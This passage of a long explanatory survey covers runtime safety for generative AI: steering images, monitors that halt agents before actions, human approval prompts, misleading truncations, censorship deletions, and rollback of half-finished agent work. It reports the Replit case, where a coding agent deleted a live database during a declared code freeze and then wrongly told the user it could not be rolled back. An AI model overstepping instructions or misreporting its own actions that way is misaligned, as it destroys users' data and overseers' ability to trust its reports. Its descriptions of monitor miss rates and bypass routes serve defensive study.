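Users can see a refusal, but steering can give them a different output from the one they asked for without their knowing. Suppose a nursing teacher asks for a picture of a severe burn, and the generator returns a mild one because "suffering" and "bodily fluids" are on SLD's list. If the teacher uses the picture in class as an example of a severe burn, it could do more harm than a refusal would have. A text answer that leaves out an overdose threshold but looks complete carries a similar risk.

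Steering also affects ordinary requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the pictures that the generator made from harmless captions with and without steering, using a version of FID that is 0 when the two sets are identical. DAG scored 23.7, about the same as the weak setting of SLD. DAG is supposed to steer only where it detects nudity, so it probably changed some pictures that needed no correction. A method that only stops outputs, such as the detector of Li, Wu and colleagues, avoids this problem because it leaves the pictures it accepts unchanged.

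Better targeting reduces these changes but can't rule them out, so the service should tell users when it has steered an output. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses, because the same technique could be used for censorship. The teacher needs a notice next to the picture, not just a general policy page. Where the exact content matters, as in medicine, it is often better to refuse openly or ask what the picture is for.

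The opposite risk is a weakened output that is still harmful. Even with Han and Lee's method, about a fifth of the pictures from risky prompts came out inappropriate. A picture with less gore or nudity usually does less harm, but a synthesis route with one step removed may still be useful to someone who can work out the missing step. When the answer consists of dangerous instructions, the service should replace all of them instead of softening them.

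Steering therefore works best when backed by the ability to stop the output. *InGuard*, which blocks some prompts, alters others and checks the picture halfway through generation, made 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes safe on its developers' own benchmark. It also blocked or noticeably altered 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than a conventional pair of filters for prompts and finished pictures.

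## Halting an agent before its next action

Agents are harder to steer or rewind than text and images because their actions change things outside the model. In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and told the agent to show all proposed changes before implementing them. The agent deleted the live database anyway, SFist reported in *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

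The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Lemkin's own posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, add that the rollback did work. The agent was wrong about whether its action was reversible, so a safety check shouldn't rely on an agent's judgement of reversibility.

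Lemkin had asked for a check before each change, but only in a prompt, which the agent could ignore. Building the check into the software that carries out the agent's actions prevents this.

### The moment between proposing and executing

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that software should treat each action an agent writes as a proposal and compare it with the actual state of the system before executing it. A valid command to shut down cloud servers could still be disastrous if one of them runs a critical database. The agent may be wrong about what the servers run, so the software checks this independently.

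In tests of the prototype, fixed rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals. A second check, which compares each proposal with the agent's stated reasons, blocked the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The protection depends on every change going through these checks, so an agent that finds a password giving it another way into the system could bypass them.

A proposed action is easier to check than streaming text because it is already fully specified. The detector still has to determine what the command would do and whether the user has allowed it.

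Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that can stop its coding agent before it acts. The check sorts actions largely by how easily someone could undo them. Reading and searching files need no check, since they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a detector. Its rules cover irreversible steps such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside the organization.

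The detector has two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. A slower stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, reduced that to 0.4%. Together they missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

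In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as covered by the user's permission. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

When the detector blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. A mistaken block therefore usually adds only one retry, which matters in a run with hundreds of actions.

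Replit's main response was to separate development databases from live ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun doing so to "prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This protection doesn't depend on a detector, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it. Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without putting live code at risk.

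### Correcting single tool calls

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests checks on individual tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. Its benchmark has 580 scenarios in six areas, including email, calendars and customer service. Before each call, one check looks for invalid or missing details, another for a required step the agent has skipped, and a third for a redundant or irrelevant call.

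The system can let the call pass, block it or return feedback. For example, if an agent proposes a calendar event without checking for conflicts, the system can return an instruction to check first. The agent gets up to two retries. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 of the 580 scenarios failed without the checks. The checks turned 30 of those failures into successes and made 2 of the other 429 scenarios fail, raising the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across six models, the checks improved the average score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the prompt changed Claude's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's.

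Most of these failures were ordinary mistakes in using tools, so the results don't show how well the checks would prevent serious harm. Naik and colleagues call the checks rule-based, but each one is a judgement by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so a mistake it makes consistently could go unnoticed.

The scenarios are also short, averaging about two dependent steps. In longer runs, the checks have more chances to block something by mistake, and the agents themselves do worse. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 82.3 on one-step scenarios to 51.2 on seven-step ones.

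### Predicting a violation with a Markov chain

A check can also estimate where a run is heading. One way is to use a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current one.

Suppose a household robot does the same task 1,000 times. In 10% of the runs it enters a risky state by leaving the kitchen with the stove on. From there, 40% of runs end in a violation and 60% end safely. All the other runs end safely. The chance of staying safe from a state $s$ is the average over the states that can follow it:

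$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,p(s')$$

A violation has the value 0 and a safe ending has the value 1. The risky state therefore has a value of 0.6, and the start has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. A monitor halts the run when the value falls below a threshold:

| Threshold | Runs halted | Violations prevented | Halted runs that would have ended safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
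| 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.97 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

Halting in the risky state prevents every violation, but 60% of the halted runs would have ended safely. No threshold can improve on this, because all 100 risky runs have the same score. The monitor would need more detailed states to separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. Suppose the pot is nearly dry in half of the risky runs, and 70% of those end in a violation, compared with 10% of the others. Halting only when the pot is nearly dry would prevent 35 of the 40 violations and reduce false stops from 60 to 15.

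*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor built on this principle. A specialist first writes yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then records 30 runs of a task and counts how often one state follows another. It adds one to the count for every possible transition so that those missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero. If a state has two possible successors and the agent went to the same one on all 30 visits, the other gets a probability of 1/32, or about 3%.

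When the chance of staying safe falls below the threshold, ProbGuard can halt the run or re-prompt the agent. A re-prompt adds a warning that names the safety rule, the current state and the predicted risk, and the agent then chooses its next action. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both options in simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
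|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest halting rule cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion to about 18% of the baseline. In every 100 runs, it prevented about 38 unsafe outcomes, but 49 fewer tasks were completed. Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of the baseline. It led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than halting below 0.5. But 14% of runs were still unsafe, which is too many if an unsafe action could start a house fire. A more cautious system could re-prompt first and halt if the next action doesn't reduce the risk.

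The strict rule probably stopped many runs because of the task itself. Without a monitor, only about 59% of runs were safe, so the average chance of staying safe was already well below 0.9 at the start. A monitor can then halt a run before the agent has done anything risky, as with the 0.97 threshold in the example. A later fall in the score is more informative because it must come from what has happened during the run. ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each household task, so the request stays the same throughout.

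The method can only predict violations that someone has defined in advance. For Lemkin's project, the states would have had to include whether a code freeze was in force and which database the agent was using. The predictions can also be wrong if the current state leaves out earlier events that matter. Thirty runs is a small sample for estimating rare transitions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a formal accuracy guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

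### Learning immediate and accumulated risk

DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) learns its own representation of a run, so nobody has to write the states by hand. It updates a numerical summary of the run at every step. Before an action goes ahead, it predicts what the summary would be afterwards and uses that prediction to calculate two scores. One estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the other estimates whether the run is approaching a harmful action.

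The training targets for the second score rise as the first hazardous action gets closer. For a step that comes $d$ steps before that action, the target is

$$e^{-(d-1)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ controls how quickly the target falls with distance. With $\rho = 2$, the targets are 1 for the step just before the hazardous action, 0.61 for the step before that and 0.37 for the one before that. Steps beyond a fixed distance get 0.

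In use, DreamGuard smooths the second score in two ways, with an exponential moving average $b$ and an average over the most recent steps $c$. It combines them with the immediate score $a$. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

$$S = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$$

If the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined score is 0.66. Several weak signs together can therefore trigger an intervention. But the last two values come from the same underlying score, so they are not independent evidence.

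DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score reaches a strict threshold. If only the combined score is high, it holds the action, which means that it interrupts the run for a more cautious response. Otherwise the action passes. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds from the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, much as Schirmer and colleagues did for text. They trained and calibrated the system only on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, and then tested it on three others as well:

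| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift result is impressive, but it may come from a small test set. All the detection and false positive rates that Lin and colleagues report for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so 96.3% could mean 26 out of 27 runs. The other benchmarks are a better guide to how DreamGuard would perform on unfamiliar work. On AgentDojo, it interrupted nearly three in ten safe runs, so a service should recalibrate it on its own agents before using it. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, so speed isn't a problem.

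### Harm spread over ordinary-looking steps

Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step is routine, but together they make a confidential file public. A check that reads only the last command may not detect that the file is confidential.

In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should judge an agent's whole run, because danger may enter through a tool's output, remain in the agent's memory and affect an action many steps later, while the final reply looks harmless. They tested detectors on ATBench, a set of 1,000 complete runs, 497 of them unsafe. Qwen3Guard, which was built to moderate text, flagged only 0.4% of the unsafe runs, or about two.

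The best version of AgentDoG 1.5, which has 4 billion parameters, flagged 75.7% of the unsafe runs and, judging by its published precision, about 19% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4, a much more general model. These figures may favour AgentDoG 1.5, because its training data came from an expanded version of the process that produced the benchmark. On R-Judge, another benchmark, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate.

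Reading more of the run doesn't always help. Claude Code's detector reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic found that adding these made the detector worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. An agent's explanation can make a bad action sound reasonable, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted. But without the explanations and tool results, the detector can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. A good compromise might be to keep the full history of actions but let the check look up important facts itself, as He and Yu propose.

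A detector that judges whole trajectories can also run too late. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes a live system that checks each run only once, just before the agent sends its final reply. Checking every tool call would slow long runs, and many agent frameworks don't give developers access to the same earlier checkpoints. On 260 tasks designed to make the agent reveal hidden prompts or other internal information, the system reduced unsafe replies from 109 to 70.

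In the Replit case, this check would have run after the deletion. At best, it could have blocked the false statement about the rollback. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent harm from earlier actions and recommend adding checks on selected tool calls and human approval for high-risk ones.

Running the same detector before each action doesn't solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues tested AgentDoG 1.5 that way on SafetyDrift, it flagged 55.6% of the unsafe runs and 59.3% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. Text detectors trained on finished answers had similar trouble with fragments.

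### How far ahead the warnings come

An alarm raised when the agent first proposes a hazardous action is still in time, because the software hasn't executed the action yet. An earlier warning is useful when a person needs time to respond, or when stopping safely takes time, as with a moving car. But the detector then has less evidence to go on.

Lin and colleagues measured how often each detector intervened before the first hazardous action was even proposed:

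| Detector and benchmark | Unsafe runs with an earlier warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard, SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, SafetyDrift | 35.5% | 59.3% |
| DreamGuard, ASSE-Security | 34.8% | 9.8% |
| DreamGuard without its first training stage, ASSE-Security | 63.0% | 92.0% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's warnings came an average of 3.63 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, the average was 0.61. An average below one suggests that runs without an early warning count as zero. If so, the runs with an early warning got it about 1.75 steps ahead on average.

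The last row of the table shows that the rate of early warnings can be misleading on its own. Without the first training stage, which teaches DreamGuard how runs normally develop, DreamGuard warned early almost twice as often but also interrupted nearly every safe run.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the ProbGuard monitor in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With a threshold of 0.7, its longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also flagged every safe drive. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged none of the safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest of these would have been useless, since the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate a result.

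DreamGuard's early warnings may also come partly from the request, because both of its scores use the task instruction as an input. As with text, testing this would require matched pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task. GuardianAgentBench already has scenarios that share a request and differ only in what the tools return. In one pair, the agent gets either a customer's complete list of five orders or a faulty list of three. The test would need pairs like this in which one of the two runs has a dangerous outcome.

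### People as interrupters

Many systems leave the final decision to a person, who can approve each action or watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. As The Decoder reported, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

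This doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users pay closer attention, because someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused. Anthropic's study also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, on complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

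Asking users to approve every action works badly when there are many actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic detector blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

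Adding the human reviewers to the detector would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because only six testers refused a command that the detector allowed. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. People might do better with their company's live database, though the decline over a session would probably still be a problem. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its product.

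Gomes and McPeak of the coding company Cursor also write, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor, too, has an interest in this claim because it promotes an automatic reviewer. In real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic detector. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

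People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may have been about quality rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

A service should ask people about plans and the few actions that would be hard to undo, and leave routine commands to automatic checks. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The approval prompt for such a change should name the affected database and show whether a tested backup exists, because the user may not know these details and the agent may be wrong about them.

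## The damage done by stopping early

Stopping an AI output early can cause harm, and the kind of harm depends on what is left behind. A user left with half an answer may act on it, while one who gets no answer can look elsewhere. An agent halted partway through a job may leave things worse than if it had never started.

### Lost answers

People whose work involves dangerous subjects are the most likely to lose a legitimate answer. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, a security engineer who needs to understand an exploit to patch it, and a historian of chemical attacks in the First World War. Harmful and harmless answers on these subjects use many of the same words and differ mainly in how much usable detail they contain, which is hard to judge from the first few words.

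Other false stops come from single words. Lenin and colleagues describe detectors reacting to "crack" as a pastry, "coke" as a drink, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights". Someone who loses an answer about photography will probably guess that the software made a mistake, but a nurse may conclude that the service treats the question as improper, and stop asking.

Many of the acceptable answers in XSTest-Response follow alarming questions. The largest StreamGuard detector of Kavumba and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.5% of the acceptable answers, and HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 5.4%, a difference of about three answers.

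Neither figure predicts how many answers a service would lose. HaloGuard 2.0's false positive rate varies widely even between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.9% |
| XSTest-Response | 5.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 17.7% |
| BeaverTails | 18.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% |

Some of this variation comes from the subjects and some from the labels. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 cases that the benchmark counted as errors by an intermediate version of the detector, and judged only two thirds of them to be mistakes. In the rest, the benchmark's label was wrong or its policy differed from theirs. A service with its own policy would also get different rates.

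The average rate is lower in everyday traffic, but it can hide who loses answers. Suppose 1% of a service's acceptable answers concern dangerous subjects, and the detector wrongly stops 5% of those but only 0.02% of the others. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 5\% + 0.99 \times 0.02\% \approx 0.07\%$$

More than 70% of the false stops fall on that 1% of answers. If the errors are independent, a nurse on a poisons ward who asks 20 such questions in a shift has a 64% chance of having at least one answer wrongly stopped.

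An explanation and a quick appeal would help the nurse most. The notice should give the reason for the stop, so that the nurse can rephrase the question or add context. An appeal that takes two days is useless during a shift, so appeals should go first to a slower, more careful detector, and then to a person if the nurse still disagrees. The service could also let some stopped answers finish without showing them to the user and have people review them, since many users will never appeal.

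Attackers can appeal too, and detailed explanations help them find wording that gets past the detector. For instructions on making a chemical weapon, where one harmful answer that the detector misses could contribute to many deaths, it seems right to stop more legitimate answers and explain less. Doing the same is much harder to defend when a nurse asks for an overdose threshold that is in a standard reference book.

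### Unequal errors between languages

False stops also fall unevenly on speakers of different languages. Lenin and colleagues tested the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 1,709 conversations, each of them in 17 languages:

| Language | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
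| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

About one answer in six is harmful. Based on that share and the published rates, the detector wrongly stopped about 182 Hindi answers and correctly stopped 221, so 45% of its stops in Hindi were mistakes, compared with about 20% in English. The conversations are the same in every language, so a difference in subjects can't explain the gap, though poor translations might explain some of it.

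The detector therefore interrupts Hindi speakers more often and protects them less. Changing the threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other, because a higher threshold would miss more than the current 22% of harmful answers and a lower one would stop more acceptable answers. The detector may do even worse on everyday Hindi, because many people mix Hindi and English in one sentence, while every example in its training data is in a single language.

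Better training data is the lasting remedy. Until it is available, a service could lower the threshold for Hindi and send every flagged answer to a stronger detector. This might reduce both kinds of error, though it would add some delay, and it works only if the second detector is good at Hindi. Appeals also need reviewers who read Hindi. A service that publishes only its average error rate will hide the problem from the people it affects.

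### Fragments that mislead

Suppose a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed bleach. The full answer would be: "Many people think you should make the child vomit. Don't do this, because the bleach will burn the throat again on its way up. Call a poison centre now." If a detector reacts to the mention of a child and a poison and stops the answer after the first sentence, the parent sees only the advice that the answer was about to correct, which is more dangerous than a refusal.

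Corrections usually come after the claim they correct, and the claim is the part that sounds dangerous. A detector is therefore likely to stop an answer just before the text that would have made it safe. For example, it could cut off a history lesson after a quote from wartime propaganda but before the explanation of why the propaganda was false.

In some languages, cutting off the last word of a sentence can reverse an instruction. The German sentence "Mischen Sie diese Reiniger nicht" means "Do not mix these cleaning products", but "nicht" ("not") comes last, so stopping one word early leaves an instruction to mix them. Releasing text only in whole sentences would prevent this error, but not the one in the bleach example.

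The usual tests of streaming detectors count how many acceptable answers a detector stops, but they don't distinguish stops before a warning from stops after it. They therefore don't measure the harm of showing readers advice without its warning. There also seems to be little research on how often people act on truncated advice. Existing benchmarks contain the complete answers, so as a first test, reviewers could read what each false stop leaves on the screen and judge whether it contradicts the rest of the answer.

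An abrupt ending may be especially harmful to someone in distress. If a person tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the reply has to mention the subject, and a self-harm detector may stop it after a few sympathetic words. The person might take the silence as rejection. Direct evidence on this also seems scarce, but the service can easily take precautions. It can end with a prepared message that explains the interruption and gives a crisis line, or offer to connect the person with someone trained to help. Letting every reply continue would be worse, because one that encourages self-harm could contribute to a death.

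When giving practical advice, the model should put the most important instruction first. If the answer had begun with "Don't make the child vomit", the parent would have had something useful even after an early stop. A buffer long enough to hold both a claim and its correction would also help, as would a notice that the answer is incomplete and the missing part may change its meaning.

### Text that vanishes from the screen

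Deleting the fragment prevents people from acting on it, but it can also make a service look as though it has something to hide. Journalists who tested DeepSeek's app in early 2025 saw such deletions on subjects other than the Uyghurs. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) reports that when its reporters asked whether Taiwan was part of China, the app gave Beijing's official position in English. In Chinese, a similar answer appeared briefly and then disappeared, and the app suggested changing the topic.

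The deleted answer apparently followed the government's line, so the filter was probably triggered by the subject rather than by what the answer claimed. The same kind of error occurs when a good answer is stopped because the question was alarming.

Asia Business Daily reported that the South Korean news agency Yonhap saw similar deletions on Android phones and iPhones when it asked in English about Chinese politics and human rights. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a later test in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates and had already named several scientists. The entire list vanished when the app began to write "Liu", the family name of Liu Xiaobo, the human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. Anyone watching could have guessed which name caused the deletion, so deleting the list drew attention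 to what it was supposed to hide.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025. They sent each service 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. The services blocked requests very consistently, but blocked answers much less consistently. Some had sent nearly complete answers to the user's computer before blocking them. Blocking answers inconsistently makes it hard for users to work out whether there is a rule and what it is.

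Chinese regulations require chatbot services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security. The Loop's *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* describes the result as self-censorship, because a company must keep correcting its chatbot's answers to avoid being blocked. Vague rules probably encourage companies to delete more than the law requires.

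A safety filter and a political one may work in exactly the same way, but we can tell them apart by what the deleted text could have done and whether the service can defend its rule openly. A synthesis route for a poison could help someone kill, and a service can tell users that it stopped one without revealing the route. Deleting a list of Nobel laureates prevents no harm, and the service couldn't explain the deletion without naming Liu. Calling a filter a safety measure proves little, since the Chinese rules also cite security.

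Even a well-meant filter needs published rules and a way to appeal, because a user who sees an answer vanish can't tell a mistake from a political decision. The service should replace the deleted text with a notice that gives the reason, and keep any harmless part of the answer. When the text is dangerous, deleting it is still better than leaving it up for others to copy.

### Agent work left half done

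An interrupted agent can cause losses that continue after it stops. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car. If a monitor wrongly halts the agent when it has booked only the flight, the user has paid to travel but has nowhere to stay. If nobody notices until the free cancellation period ends, the user could lose the whole fare.

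The damage depends on where the halt comes. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's records to a new database:

| Last step completed | What a halt leaves behind | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Close the shop to new orders | A shop that can't sell anything | Reopen it |
| Copy the records | A closed shop and two identical databases | Reopen it with the old database |
| Reopen with the new database | A working shop, with the old records still available | Keep both until someone has checked the copy |
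| Delete the old database | A working shop with no way back except a backup | Restore the backup if the copy is faulty |

The safest place to pause is after the third step. If the monitor raises a doubtful alarm during the copying, the system should reopen the shop with the old database before waiting for a person. If the alarm suggests that the agent is copying the records to an attacker's server, the system should halt at once, even though this leaves the shop closed.

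Database designers have a standard solution to this problem. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all, but transactions that run for a long time can severely slow down everything else. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and gives each one a compensating transaction $C_i$ to reverse its effects. If the job fails after step $j$, the system performs

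$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

The system undoes the agent's steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent has booked a flight and then an airport transfer to match it, the system cancels the transfer before the flight.

Perera and colleagues' software for agents, RAC, records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and undoes each step with a matching tool, such as `cancelFlight` for `bookFlight`, using details like the confirmation number. It then gives the agent a summary so that the agent doesn't charge a fee for a change that has been undone.

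In one test, an agent had to book separate flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and an earlier system called SagaLLM succeeded in one. Agents without dedicated undo software failed every time, even when their instructions explained how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all the systems failed in all three runs. The test is too small to rank the systems, but it gives little reason to assume that an automatic undo will work.

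Undoing can also get out of control. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions on a scheduling task in which machines had permanently broken down. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might behave differently. Limiting the number of undo steps seems sensible in any case.

Another approach is to have a separate agent undo the work. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, which acts in short batches. An Undo Agent keeps a stack of the system's actions and can reverse a batch that makes the situation worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working and remembering over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

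*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world, and the two have to match after a rollback. If software restores the agent's memory to the moment before it booked a flight but leaves the booking in place, the agent may book a second one.

Even a clean halt leaves the user's task unfinished. In tests by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks under the strictest halting rule than with re-prompting.

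### What an undo cannot restore

A payment may be refunded, but people who have read a message don't forget it when it is deleted. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, restoring a backup can't meet the last condition.

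One paper classified 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale, from no effect to effects that nobody can undo. About 62% of the tools change nothing, such as those that only read information. Of the other 203, 115 have effects that nobody can undo. These labels are drafts. One author, working with AI assistance, later reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75. Most of the changes were to a more severe level, so the draft may understate how severe the tools' effects are.

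If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky because an email tool may have no way to recall a message, so RAC could skip the email and report a successful rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier is safer because it puts unfamiliar tools in the most severe class.

An undo can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both changes. A method that compared the versions kept the other person's change, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent created also removes any rows that others have since added. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent started, so the undo would pass a simple check.

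When several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as a problem for current systems. It also proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

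The strictest checks probably belong just before an agent takes actions such as sending money or publishing a file. A mistaken pause there usually causes some delay, while a missed one may lose the money or expose a secret. When the agent is making a private edit and a copy has been saved, letting it continue is often safer than halting it halfway. The software that undoes the agent's actions should also be separate from the agent, since the system may have halted the agent because its judgement was unreliable.

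### Learning from interruptions

If an agent is still learning, a stop can also change how it behaves later. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half of the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the interrupted trips earn nothing, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

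Their first step is to make an interruption replace the robot's own action for a while, so that it looks as if the robot had chosen to go inside. Whether this prevents the distortion depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

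Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, even if a person forced it.

In a simplified version of the warehouse, set $\gamma$ to 1 and end each trip when the robot comes back inside. Once outside, it can carry a box for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0. A person forces it to return on half of its trips:

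| Choice | Value without interruptions | Value with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes indoors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go outside, learned by Q-learning | 1 | 1 |
| Go outside, learned by Sarsa | 1 | 0.5 |

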